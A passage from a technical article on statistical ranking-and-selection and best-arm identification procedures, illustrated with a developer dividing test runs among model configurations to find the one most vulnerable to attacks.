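Nobody would use such a procedure, and for many sensible ones the PCS guarantee does imply PGS. This holds if the candidates' final averages are independent. Suppose B is only 0.02 behind A, and we lower B's true rate until it is exactly δ behind. The PCS guarantee now applies, so with probability at least 1 − α, A outscores every other candidate, including all the bad ones. Lowering B did not affect the averages of A or the bad candidates, so A already outscored all the bad candidates with at least that probability before the change. Whenever it does, the winner is A or another good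 candidate. This argument covers Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures. It also works if the candidates' scores are correlated, as they are when all candidates face the same test items, provided that changing one candidate's true mean leaves the joint distribution of the other averages unchanged.

Elimination breaks this condition, because one candidate's scores affect how many runs another receives. Eckman and Henderson prove that a weaker condition is sufficient, namely that raising any candidate's true mean never makes the selection of a different candidate more likely. An example from Hayter (1994) violates even this weaker condition. The procedure gives A, B and C some initial runs, keeps the two with the highest averages, tests those again and selects the one with the higher overall average. Suppose A is the riskiest, B is the second riskiest and the second stage is very long. A then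 wins whenever it survives the first stage, so it loses only when both B and C initially outscore it. Making C riskier makes this more likely, and B wins when it happens. The procedure may still have a PGS guarantee, but this condition can't be used to prove it. Eckman and Henderson also give a looser condition, which Hayter's example doesn't violate, that raising a candidate's mean must not make the selection of an inferior candidate more likely. This condition is also hard to verify.

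As a result, few elimination procedures had a proven PGS guarantee when Eckman and Henderson reviewed them in 2018. They judged the published proof for Kim–Nelson incorrect and found no proof for Frazier's procedure. A parallel procedure from *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) has a proven PGS guarantee because it follows its elimination rounds with a stage like Rinott's.

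Ma and Henderson (2017), in *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection*, present a procedure that keeps upper and lower confidence limits for every candidate throughout testing instead of eliminating candidates. It stops once the leader's lower limit is higher than every rival's upper limit minus δ.

For scores between 0 and 1, a simple rule also guarantees PGS without assuming a normal distribution. Even-Dar and colleagues (2006) give every candidate (2/δ²)·ln(2k/α) runs and select the one with the highest average. The developer would need 4,239 runs per candidate, more than four times Bechhofer's 934. Dong and Zhu (2017) note in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions* that when scores are neither normal nor confined to a known range, the guarantees hold only asymptotically, for example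 in the limit as δ shrinks to zero. If harm scores are rarely but enormously high, the procedure may therefore miss its target probability at any practical sample size.

### How conservative the procedures are

These procedures have to work in the hardest case, so they usually take more runs than the actual candidates require. With 934 runs each, the developer would name A about 99% of the time, although about 430 runs each would have met the 95% target. Kim–Nelson also exceeds its target here. It allows a 1.25% chance of error in each of A's four comparisons, but only B is close enough to A for an error to be at all likely, so the total chance of error is at most about 1.25% instead of the permitted 5%. Frazier's procedure avoids the inefficiency of adding up errors across comparisons, but it also exceeds its target when the true means are easier to tell apart than in the least favourable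 configuration.

Branke and colleagues ran simulations of KN++, a later version of Kim–Nelson that keeps updating its variance estimates. With five candidates whose means were half a standard deviation apart, they tried values of δ from 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. The error rate depended heavily on δ, and at the smaller values KN++ took many more runs than its target required.

Results against Bayesian stopping rules were more mixed. When two candidates were half a standard deviation apart, KN++ needed fewer runs than a rule based on EOC if a fairly high error rate was acceptable. When the gap was more than about 0.71 standard deviations, KN++ needed more runs than the EOC rule at every error probability above 0.001. In tests with randomly drawn means, which Branke and colleagues regard as more realistic than regular patterns, a Bayesian procedure that concentrated its runs on the close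 contenders typically needed fewer runs than KN++ and met its target more closely. Eckman and Henderson cite a larger 2007 study by Branke and colleagues as further evidence that Bayesian procedures tend to be more efficient.

Supporters of worst-case guarantees can reply that they want protection for the particular models under test, not efficiency on average. As Chick and colleagues explain, a Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over a prior distribution of possible means. A procedure that does well on random draws from that prior may do badly on the models being tested. An outside evaluator may also have trouble persuading a developer to accept a prior, which a worst-case guarantee does not need.

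This reply is less convincing for PCS than for PGS. Eckman and Henderson expect near ties when there are many candidates or when an earlier search has picked out similar ones, and versions of one model with slightly different filters may well be nearly tied. A PCS guarantee with an indifference zone then does not apply. They also cite Parnes and Srinivasan (1986), who argued that such a guarantee is useful only to someone who is almost certain that the lead exceeds δ, or who thinks a large error is unlikely when it does not. Either belief is an informal prior, which the worst-case approach was supposed to avoid. An evaluator who wants worst-case protection should therefore ask for PGS. Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures provide it without extra runs, but the evaluator then gives up most of the runs that could be saved by dropping candidates early.

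## How should a fixed number of runs be divided among the candidates?

A developer limited to 1,000 runs can't keep testing until a guarantee takes effect, but can still do better than an even split, which gives too many runs to D and E. The best-known method is optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in 1995 and developed with colleagues in a 2000 paper. It divides a fixed number of runs to make PCS nearly as high as possible.

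### Deriving OCBA

The derivation starts by assuming that the true means and variances are known. Even then, PCS has no simple formula, so OCBA minimises the summed pairwise error, the same upper bound as before. If A is the riskiest candidate and candidate i gets nᵢ runs, the sum is

Σ Φ(−gapᵢ/√vᵢ), where vᵢ = σ_A²/n_A + σᵢ²/nᵢ.

Here σ² is the variance of a single score, and vᵢ is the squared standard error of A's observed lead over candidate i. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this sum is a convex function of the candidates' shares at any budget, so a division that no small shift of runs can improve is the best one.

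At that division, one more run must reduce the sum by the same amount whichever candidate gets it. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the error of pair i rises with vᵢ. An extra run on candidate i lowers vᵢ by about σᵢ²/nᵢ², so it reduces the sum by gᵢσᵢ²/nᵢ². An extra run on A helps in every comparison at once and reduces the sum by (σ_A²/n_A²)·Σgᵢ. Setting all these reductions equal and eliminating the gᵢ gives the number of runs for A:

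n_A = σ_A·√(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²).

If all variances are equal and each of the k − 1 other candidates gets n runs, A gets n√(k − 1) runs. A gets more runs than the others because its average is used in every comparison.

Dividing the remaining runs among the other candidates takes two simplifications. In the exact condition, the quantity gapᵢ²/(2vᵢ) plus some logarithmic terms must be the same for every candidate. The first part grows in proportion to the budget and the logarithmic terms do not, so OCBA drops them, leaving gapᵢ²/vᵢ equal for all. It then assumes that A has far more runs than any other candidate, so that σ_A²/n_A is negligible and vᵢ is roughly σᵢ²/nᵢ. The result is that each candidate other than A gets runs in proportion to

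σᵢ²/gapᵢ².

A candidate half as far behind A as another gets four times as many runs. The second simplification is more accurate with many candidates, because the ratio of any other candidate's runs to A's is at most on the order of 1/√k, as Cao and colleagues show.

For the developer's configurations, σ²/gap² is 75 for B, 16 for C, 3.26 for D and 2.25 for E. The square-root formula then gives 81.7 for A. Scaling these values to a total of 1,000 gives about 458 runs for A, 421 for B, 90 for C, 18 for D and 13 for E.

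| | Runs under OCBA | Chance of outscoring A, even split | Same, OCBA | Chance × gap, even split | Same, OCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 421 | 0.131 | 0.048 | 0.0066 | 0.0024 |
| C | 90 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| D | 18 | below 0.00001 | 0.012 | below 0.00001 | 0.0021 |
| E | 13 | below 0.00001 | 0.010 | below 0.00001 | 0.0020 |
| Sum | | 0.141 | 0.087 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 |

The summed error falls from about 0.14 to 0.09, but the summed EOC rises slightly, from 0.0076 to 0.0082. OCBA minimises only the error, so it greatly reduces the chance of confusing A with B while allowing a chance of about 1% each for the more serious mistakes of naming D or E. The table also makes OCBA look somewhat better than it is, because the normal approximation is poor for success-or-failure scores with so few attempts. E reaches an observed rate of 0.31 with only four successes in 13 attempts,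 and an exact calculation gives it about a 2.4% chance of outscoring A.

### The sequential version

In practice the developer doesn't know the true rates, and has to estimate them from the same runs that it is trying to divide well. Hong and colleagues list the steps of the sequential procedure:

1. Give every candidate the same small number of initial runs, at least five.
2. Calculate each candidate's average and sample variance. Call the candidate with the highest average the leader, and take each other candidate's distance from it as the estimated gap.
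3. Add a batch of new runs to the total so far, and use the two formulas to divide this larger total.
4. Give each candidate the runs it still needs to reach its new number. A candidate that already has more than that gets none.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then name the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose after 50 runs each, A has 14 successes, B has 13, C has 9, D has 6 and E has 5. For a new total of 350 runs, the formulas give A about 173, B about 169 and the other three fewer than 10 between them. Since C, D and E already have 50 runs each, the next 100 runs all go to A and B. If C later turned out closer to the leader, its share would rise again.

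Cao and colleagues assign runs one at a time, each to the candidate furthest below its target number of runs. In either version, unlucky early results can leave a dangerous candidate with too few runs, so the estimated division may be much worse than the ideal one.

### The decay rate of the error

OCBA rests on an upper bound and on normal scores. In 2004, Glynn and Juneja gave the problem a more general foundation with large-deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. Suppose that candidate i always gets a fixed share pᵢ of a total of T runs. If extreme scores are rare enough, then as T grows,

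−(1/T)·ln P(wrong selection) → the smallest of the Gᵢ(p_A, pᵢ).

Each Gᵢ is the exponential rate at which candidate i's chance of outscoring A falls. For normal scores,

Gᵢ = gapᵢ²/(2(σ_A²/p_A + σᵢ²/pᵢ)),

while scores of 0 and 1 have rate functions of their own.

As the budget grows, the chance of a wrong selection shrinks at the same exponential rate as the error for the pair of candidates that is hardest to tell apart. With k candidates, this chance is at least as large as the largest pairwise error and at most k − 1 times as large. The factor k − 1 does not grow with the budget, so it does not affect the exponential rate.

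The best shares therefore make the slowest rate as fast as possible. If C's error fell faster than B's, the developer could speed up B's by moving some of C's runs to B. No such improvement is possible once all the rates are equal and A's share satisfies the square-root formula. For normal scores, equal rates mean equal values of gapᵢ²/vᵢ, which is the condition OCBA reaches after its first simplification. OCBA's rule differs only because of its second simplification, which assumes that A has far more runs than the others.

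In the example, OCBA does almost as well in the long run as the division with equal rates. That division would give about 480 runs to A, 449 to B, 54 to C, 10 to D and 7 to E. Its decay rate is 1.46 per 1,000 runs, compared with 1.38 for OCBA and 0.63 for the even split. OCBA would therefore need less than half as many runs as an even split to reach a very small error.

Glynn and Juneja prove that when scores have no upper limit, estimating the decay rate from the scores and using it to calculate how many runs are enough for a given error cannot give a general guarantee. Any procedure that keeps the error below a chosen level for every set of such distributions needs an infinite number of runs on average, even if extreme scores are rare and the riskiest candidate is known to lead by a minimum margin. A guarantee is possible if the evaluator knows a bound on the scores, as with attacks that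 only succeed or fail.

### What goes wrong at real budgets

With 1,000 runs, the division with the best decay rate is worse than the even split. It gives B, C, D and E each a chance of about 4% of outscoring A, so the summed error is about 0.17. Equal chances are harmless in the long run because all four shrink together at the fastest possible rate. But under the normal approximation, this division has a larger error than OCBA's until about 17,000 runs, when both errors are below one in a hundred billion.

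Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024), in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation*, explain why the decay rate is a poor guide at small budgets. It depends only on the hardest pair to tell apart, so it is the same whether A has one close rival or ten. It also leaves out any factor in the error that changes more slowly than an exponential, and such factors matter a great deal when the error is still 5% or 10%.

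Cao and colleagues show how much the best division can depend on the budget. They took three candidates, each with a standard deviation of 6, with the second and third behind the best by 1 and 2, and searched exhaustively for the shares that gave the highest PCS. For comparison, the last row gives OCBA's shares, which are the same at every budget.

| Total runs | Best candidate | Second | Third |
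|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| 50 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 200 | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| 500 | 44% | 40% | 17% |
| OCBA | 45% | 44% | 11% |

With 20 runs, the best division gives the most runs to the weakest candidate, which is the reverse of the OCBA allocation. Even with 500 runs, the weakest candidate should get about 50% more runs than it does under OCBA.

The results at the smallest budgets are related to another effect, in which giving the best candidate more runs can lower PCS. Suppose ten candidates are almost tied and A is slightly the best. If A has few runs, its average varies widely and will sometimes be far above all the others. With more runs, A's average will usually be closer to its true mean, which is barely higher than the rest, and at least one of the nine rivals will probably have a high average by luck. The pairwise sum does not capture this effect because it counts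 the chance of A falling below each rival separately, although when A's average is low, it usually falls below several rivals at once.

Shi and colleagues tested such a case with ten candidates whose means were only 0.001 apart and whose variances were 1 or 2. After ten initial runs per candidate, each procedure allocated 100 more. The even split ended with a PCS of about 13%, compared with 10% for a random guess. PCS fell during testing under every procedure except one, which Shi and colleagues had designed for this situation. That procedure gave the best candidate less than 5% of the budget, while OCBA gave it more than a third. An evaluator in this position has learned almost nothing about which candidate is riskiest, so more runs or a wider tolerance would help more than a better division of the runs.

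### Corrections for a finite budget

The budget-adaptive rule of Cao and colleagues keeps an approximation to the logarithmic terms that OCBA drops. Let Iᵢ = σᵢ²/gapᵢ², and let S be the total of these values, including the one that the square-root formula gives for A. The rule multiplies the OCBA share of each candidate other than A by

αᵢ = (λ − 2·ln Iᵢ)/(1 + T/S),

where λ is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. A's share again follows from the square-root formula. The factor is below 1 for the candidate that is hardest to tell from A and above 1 for the easiest, and it approaches 1 for all of them as the budget grows. (At very small budgets, the formula can produce a negative share, so the rule then uses the shares for the smallest budget at which this doesn't happen.)

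For the developer, S is about 178. With 1,000 runs, the rule reduces B's share by 9% and nearly doubles E's, so A gets 434 runs, B 383, C 124, D 34 and E 25. The summed error is then about 0.066, compared with 0.087 for OCBA. The lowest possible value is 0.065, so the approximation is close to optimal here.

Cao and colleagues tested two sequential versions, both of which estimate the means and variances as they go. The first calculates the shares for the final budget, and the second calculates them as if testing would end after the next run. The table shows the PCS at the largest budget in each test.

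| Test problem | Runs | Even split | OCBA | Final-budget version | Next-run version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 candidates, equal variances | 1,000 | 0.876 | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| 10 candidates, better ones more variable | 3,000 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| 50 candidates, equal variances | 5,000 | 0.725 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| 500 candidates, random means and variances | 80,000 | 0.780 | 0.834 | 0.940 | 0.954 |
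| 10 pairs of warehouse locations | 800 | 0.872 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.976 |

In the first problem, OCBA with 400 runs did slightly better than the even split with 800 (0.856 against 0.846). The corrections reduced the remaining errors by roughly a third or more in most problems, and by about two thirds or more with 500 candidates. Their advantage was much smaller at the lowest budgets. In the second problem, with 50 runs, every method had a PCS between 0.38 and 0.41, and OCBA was no better than the even split.

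The next-run version usually did slightly better at larger budgets, which is surprising because it does not use the final budget. At every step it allocates runs as if the budget were small, so it gives more runs to candidates that look harmless. Part of its advantage may therefore come from correcting unlucky early results, and not from a division that would be better if the means were known.

Shi and colleagues instead improve the approximation to the error itself. Let zᵢ = gapᵢ/√vᵢ, which is A's true lead over candidate i in standard errors. For normal scores, the first term of their series gives

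P(wrong selection) ≈ Σ φ(zᵢ)/zᵢ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Unlike the decay rate, this sum includes every rival and depends on the size of the budget. Further terms make each pairwise error more accurate, but they didn't improve selection in the tests. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the pairwise errors, which the sum leaves out and which can be larger than the extra terms.

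After each run, their procedure, finite computing budget allocation, estimates how much one more run on each candidate would reduce the sum. It then picks the candidate, excluding the leader, with the largest estimated reduction. That candidate gets the next run if the leader already has more runs than the square-root formula requires. Otherwise, the leader gets it.

Shi and colleagues compared the procedures on 50 candidates with 1,000 runs. When the means were evenly spaced 0.1 apart and every variance was 4, PCS was 0.577 for the new procedure, 0.564 for OCBA and 0.303 for the even split. When the means were drawn at random between 0 and 5, the figures were 0.916, 0.813 and 0.490. When the variances were unequal, the new procedure again beat OCBA by only 1 or 2 percentage points with evenly spaced means and by 7 to 10 points with random ones.

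The same sum gives a rough estimate of PCS after testing. In a test with 100 candidates and 1,000 runs, the true PCS was 0.85, while the estimate averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.36 across repetitions. At 5,000 runs, the true PCS and the average estimate were both 0.98, and the estimate's standard deviation was 0.08. A developer could use the estimate as a warning that the budget was too small, but at 1,000 runs it varied far too much to report as a measure of confidence.

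All of these tests used normal or approximately normal scores, and the inventors of each procedure ran its tests. The evidence for correcting OCBA at small budgets is fairly consistent, but the gain could be much larger or smaller on success-or-failure scores.

### Dividing runs to minimise EOC

A safety team that cares about the size of a miss will want to minimise the sum of gap × pairwise error instead of the error alone. Hong and colleagues mention two allocations for this purpose. One is an OCBA-type procedure that He and colleagues (2007) derived from the linear loss, and the other is an allocation that Gao and colleagues (2017) derived from large-deviations theory.

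As the budget grows without limit, the two aims lead to the same division. Multiplying a pairwise error probability by a fixed gap doesn't change how fast it decays, so the pair that is hardest to tell apart still determines the rate. At a finite budget, the gap makes it worth giving more runs to candidates that are far behind, because wrongly naming one of them would be a more serious mistake. The square-root formula for A stays the same, since its derivation doesn't depend on how heavily each mistake counts.

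The table below compares six ways to divide the developer's 1,000 runs, using the true rates and the normal approximation. The last two come from minimising each sum numerically, which is easy when the means and variances are known.

| Division | A | B | C | D | E | Summed error | Summed EOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.141 | 0.0076 |
| Equal decay rates | 480 | 449 | 54 | 10 | 7 | 0.171 | 0.0225 |
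| OCBA | 458 | 421 | 90 | 18 | 13 | 0.087 | 0.0082 |
| Budget-adaptive OCBA | 434 | 383 | 124 | 34 | 25 | 0.066 | 0.0040 |
| Lowest summed error | 429 | 372 | 137 | 36 | 26 | 0.065 | 0.0039 |
| Lowest summed EOC | 416 | 342 | 164 | 45 | 33 | 0.067 | 0.0037 |

OCBA's poor EOC comes mostly from its large-budget simplifications, which leave D and E with too few runs, and has little to do with its aim of maximising PCS. The division that minimises the summed error has an EOC of 0.0039, almost as low as the 0.0037 of the division designed for EOC. Moving about 30 runs from A to D and E, and about 50 from B to C, is enough to halve OCBA's EOC. At a budget of this size, adjusting the division to the budget therefore matters more than choosing between PCS and EOC.

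### Expected value of information

Chick and Inoue (2001) took a Bayesian approach, which accounts for uncertainty about the means from the start instead of deriving a rule for known means and then inserting estimates. As Hong and colleagues describe it, each candidate's unknown mean has a probability distribution centred on its observed average, and the procedure divides the next batch of runs to minimise the expected loss from selecting a candidate right after that batch. This problem has no exact formula, so they minimised an upper bound on the loss. With a linear loss, each candidate's total number of runs is proportional to √(σ̂ᵢ²ηᵢ), where σ̂ᵢ² is its sample variance and the weight ηᵢ is high if the candidate could plausibly overtake the leader. The leader's weight is the sum of all the others, which leads to the same square-root formula as in OCBA. If a candidate already has more runs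 than its target, the procedure leaves it out of the batch and recalculates the rest. Chick and Inoue also gave a version for PCS. A later variant by Chick and colleagues (2010) gives each batch to a single candidate, which avoids most of the approximations and performs better, especially when the budget is small.

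## How close can a procedure come to the ideal division without knowing the answer?

The best divisions in the last section depend on the true rates. A procedure that has to estimate these rates as it goes can fall well short of the best division, especially after an unlucky start.

### How an unlucky start can starve the riskiest candidate

Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, examined this problem in sequential OCBA with normal scores. They proved that each candidate's share of the runs does converge to its OCBA share as the budget grows. Under fixed shares, the error falls exponentially, and researchers seem to have assumed that the same holds for any procedure whose shares converge to the right values. Wu and Zhou showed that it does not. If each candidate gets the same number of initial runs n₀ whatever the total budget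 T, the probability of a wrong selection is at least

C·T^(−(k−1)(n₀−1)),

where C is a constant. This is a power of T, and any exponential eventually falls below it.

The proof describes one way for the procedure to fail. Suppose that after the first stage B leads, while A, C, D and E all have low averages and, by chance, almost no variation in their scores. OCBA then treats their low averages as very precise. The share it gives a candidate is at most the candidate's sample standard deviation divided by the leader's. If that ratio is below n₀/T for all four, their targets never exceed the n₀ runs each already has, so all the remaining runs go to B and the other four estimates never change. The chance of such small sample variances falls only as a power of T.

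With five candidates and n₀ = 5, the power is 16, so doubling the budget divides this lower bound by about 65,000. Wu and Zhou point out that an even split must have a smaller error than OCBA once the budget is large enough, but perhaps only when both errors are already close to zero. This would explain why OCBA does so much better in experiments.

The danger is much greater with success-or-failure scores if the developer uses the plain sample variance. A has a 17% chance of resisting all of its first five attacks. Its sample variance is then zero, so its OCBA share is also zero. As long as some other configuration has had at least one successful attack, A never gets another run. The error therefore stays above 16% however large the budget. With 20 initial runs, the chance that A resists every attack is below 0.1%.

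Wu and Zhou restore an exponential decrease by making n₀ a fixed fraction of the budget. The midpoint between the true rates of A and B is 0.275. If A's average stays above 0.275 from the end of the first stage onwards, and all the other averages stay below it, the procedure selects A however it divides the remaining runs. A longer first stage makes it exponentially less likely that any average will later be on the wrong side of 0.275. However, it also gives D and E more runs than they need. With a fraction of 10% per configuration, the developer would divide half of the 1,000 runs evenly before adapting at all. Wu and Zhou report that a well-chosen fraction also improved PCS considerably in their numerical tests.

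### Successive Rejects

Another way to protect candidates from bad luck is to fix the schedule in advance and use the scores only to decide which candidates continue. Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced in 2010, drops one candidate at a time:

1. Calculate L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).
2. In phase j, give every remaining candidate more runs until it has (T − k)/(L·(k + 1 − j)) in total, rounded up.
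3. Drop the candidate with the lowest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for phases 1 to k − 1, and name the last candidate left.

With five configurations and 1,000 runs, L is about 1.78. The first configuration eliminated gets 112 runs, the second 140, the third 186, and the last two 279 each. Under the normal approximation, the developer would name the wrong configuration about 9% of the time, compared with 13% for an even split.

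The procedure's error bound uses a measure of how hard the candidates are to tell apart. Rank the candidates from riskiest to safest, and let gap₍ᵢ₎ be the gap of the one in place i. The hardness H₂ is the largest value of i/gap₍ᵢ₎² for i from 2 to k. Audibert and colleagues prove that for independent scores between 0 and 1,

P(wrong selection) ≤ (k(k − 1)/2)·exp(−(T − k)/(L·H₂)).

The schedule is designed to give this bound. When phase j begins, only j − 1 candidates have dropped out, so at least one of the j safest is still being tested. The riskiest candidate can drop out only if its measured average is lower than that safer candidate's, even though its true average is higher by at least gap₍ᵢ₎, where i = k + 1 − j. Each remaining candidate has had about (T − k)/(L·i) runs by the end of the phase, so the number of runs times the squared gap is at least (T − k)/(L·H₂) in every phase. Early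 comparisons can use fewer runs because the safer candidate is further behind.

For the developer, H₂ is 2/0.05² = 800, because B is in second place with a gap of 0.05. At 1,000 runs, the bound on the probability of error is about 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 5% only at about 7,560 runs, while about 1,550 would be enough according to the normal approximation. The bound shows how the error depends on the gaps and the budget, but the developer could not use it to plan a test.

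### Sequential Halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed Sequential Halving in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. The procedure divides the budget equally among log₂k rounds (rounded up), splits each round's runs evenly among the remaining candidates, and keeps the better half after each round.

Suppose the developer adds three configurations that are as safe as E and has a budget of 2,400 runs. Eight candidates need three rounds of 800 runs:

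| Round | Candidates | Runs each in this round | Runs each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

The version in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) compares averages from the current round only, so the final choice depends on 400 runs per candidate. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) instead lets results accumulate from round to round, so if the scores are averages, all 700 runs count. In the example, the chance of a wrong selection is about 6% with current-round averages and about 2% with all the data, compared with 8% to 9% for an even split of 300 runs each.

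Karnin and colleagues' error bound is 3·log₂k·exp(−T/(8·H₂·log₂k)). It has the same general form as the bound for Successive Rejects, but its constants are even looser. For these eight configurations, it falls to 5% only at about 100,000 runs. The bound is especially weak when many candidates are close together. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that if every rival trails by the same small amount ε, the bound guarantees nothing at budgets well below k/ε². The paper's sharper analysis covers the chance of naming a nearly best candidate and shows that Sequential Halving's worst-case simple regret (EOC) is within a constant factor of the lowest any procedure can achieve.

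The choice between the two procedures may depend on how often the team can stop to look at the results. With eight candidates, Successive Rejects has seven phases and Sequential Halving has three rounds. Fewer stops help if human graders score the answers in batches.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that, under Sequential Halving, the observed average of a candidate that is not selected is too low on average. A candidate that looks safe by chance gets no more runs, so later results cannot correct its score. A developer who publishes the observed attack rates of all eight configurations would therefore tend to understate the risk of the seven that were not selected.

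### Why the fixed-precision problem has a known optimum

When testing can continue until the evidence is strong enough, researchers know both the best possible performance and a procedure that attains it in the limit of very small errors. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, summarises the result, which Garivier and Kaufmann published in 2016. Consider any procedure that keeps the chance of a wrong selection at or below α, whatever the true means are. As α shrinks towards zero, its average number of runs is at least about Γ·ln(1/α), where

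1/Γ = max over shares w of [min over alternatives ν of Σ wᵢ·KL(μᵢ, νᵢ)].

Here μᵢ is candidate i's true mean, and an alternative ν is any set of means with a different riskiest candidate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μᵢ, νᵢ) is the average evidence that one run of candidate i provides against νᵢ when μᵢ is true. The best shares of runs build up evidence as quickly as possible against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

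Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, calculates these shares as if the current averages were the true means and gives the next run to a candidate that is below its share. It also ensures that no candidate goes too long without a run. Testing stops when the evidence against every alternative passes a threshold that depends on α. The average number of runs then matches the lower bound for every set of means with a single riskiest candidate. For normal scores, the optimal shares also give the best decay rate under a fixed budget. In the developer's case, Γ is about 685 under the normal approximation, so once α is small, each tenfold reduction in α requires about 1,600 more runs.

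Top-two sampling, which Russo introduced in 2016, is a simpler alternative that avoids calculating the shares. The procedure keeps a probability distribution for each candidate's true mean and draws one value from each. The candidate with the highest value gets the next run with a preset probability, often one half. Otherwise, the procedure draws new values until a different candidate comes first, and that candidate gets the run. Close contenders get most of the runs because they win most of these draws.

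Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, describe both Track-and-Stop and top-two procedures as optimal for fixed precision across all sets of means, but warn that any procedure with this property can be arbitrarily worse under a fixed budget. This is because the estimates can change drastically late in testing, after the procedure has divided most of its runs using the wrong ones. Such a change is exponentially unlikely, so it barely affects the average number of runs in a fixed-precision problem. With a fixed budget, however, the aim is to minimise the probability of error, which is also exponentially small, and these rare cases may account for most of it.

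### The price of not knowing how hard the problem is

Audibert and colleagues also studied UCB-E, which always runs the candidate whose average plus √(a/n) is highest, where n is the candidate's number of runs so far. With the best setting of a, its error is at most 2Tk·exp(−(T − k)/(18·H₁)). Here H₁ is the sum of 1/gap² over all the candidates, with the smallest gap standing in for the riskiest candidate's own. Apart from H₁, the exponent has no factor that grows with the number of candidates, whereas the bound for Successive Rejects also has L. But the best setting of a depends on H₁, which the evaluator doesn't know. Audibert and colleagues did not believe that estimating H₁ during testing would solve this problem in general, partly because too high an estimate makes the procedure explore too little.

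Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that this extra factor is unavoidable. Let H be the sum of 1/gap² over all candidates except the riskiest. When the budget and the permitted difficulty are large enough, then for every procedure there is some set of k candidates on which

P(wrong selection) ≥ (1/6)·exp(−400·T/(H·ln k)).

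The lower bound shows that, as the number of candidates k grows, no procedure can keep the error to about exp(−T/H) without knowing H in advance. Many researchers had expected that some procedure could, since fixed-precision procedures need only about H·ln(1/α) runs when α is small. Not knowing H multiplies the number of runs needed by a factor of order ln k. Successive Rejects matches this order, so no procedure can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

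Carpentier and Locatelli's proof uses k closely related problems with success-or-failure scores. One candidate always has a success rate of 1/2, and the others normally have lower rates. In each problem except the first, one of the others is instead as far above 1/2 as it is normally below, which makes it the best. Even a procedure that is given the full list of problems makes the stated error on at least one of them, because it is not told which problem it is running on and the problems differ in difficulty. The constant 400 is far too large for the bound to predict the error in a test of five or ten configurations, so the proof does not establish how much a practical evaluator loses.

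### Goldberger's proof

The natural benchmark for a procedure's decay rate is the static oracle, the best fixed division that someone who already knew the true means could choose. Qin asked whether the fixed-budget problem has a "complexity", meaning a decay rate for each set of means that no procedure can beat and that a single procedure attains for every set. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier had shown that it does for two candidates with normal scores and known variances, where the best division gives each candidate test runs in proportion to its standard deviation.

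According to Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, Degenne (2023) proved in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that no complexity exists for two candidates with success-or-failure scores. For normal scores with variance 1, Degenne's proof worked only with at least e^(80/3) candidates, or about 380 billion. Goldberger proved that no complexity exists for three or more candidates. This result covers normal scores with a known common variance, success-or-failure scores and other one-parameter natural exponential families.

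The proof uses results that could mislead an evaluator in more than one way. Take three candidates X, Y and Z, with normal scores of variance 1, and let L now stand for a very large number:

| | X | Y | Z | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed averages | 0 | −1 | −L³ | X |
| True means, case 1 | −√L | √L − 1 | −L³ | Y |
| True means, case 2 | 0 | −1 | L³·√L | Z |

Suppose the observed averages are those in the first row. Any procedure whose error approaches zero for every set of means as the number of runs grows will normally select X, having divided its runs among the candidates in some particular way. In cases 1 and 2, selecting X is a mistake. The probability of this mistake depends on how many runs went to the candidates with misleading averages, because an average over more runs is less likely to be misleading.

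In case 1, the averages of X and Y are wrong by √L, while Z's is correct. Only the runs on X and Y help prevent the mistake, and its probability decays at a rate of L/2 times their combined share. The static oracle for case 1 divides nearly all its runs evenly between X and Y and achieves a decay rate of about L/2. To match it, a procedure that gets the first row must have given nearly all its runs to X and Y.

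In case 2, only Z's average is wrong, so only the runs on Z help. The static oracle has to separate Z from two rivals that are about equally far behind, which makes its decay rate (1 + √2)², or about 5.83, times smaller than Z's misleading average would allow if Z had all the runs. A procedure can match the oracle's rate by giving Z 1/5.83, or about 17%, of the runs. The shares required in the two cases add up to 117%. The best compromise reduces both shares in the same proportion, so the procedure achieves at most 1/1.17, or about 85%, of the static oracle's decay rate in at least one of the two cases.

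Each further candidate adds another case in which it is secretly the riskiest, and so another claim on the same runs. For k candidates, Goldberger proves that every procedure has at least one set of means on which its decay rate is at most

1/(1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))²), with j running from 3 to k,

times that of the static oracle. This is about 85% for three candidates, 71% for five, 55% for ten and 29% for a hundred. At 55% of the decay rate, a procedure needs about 1.8 times as many runs as the static oracle to reach the same very small error.

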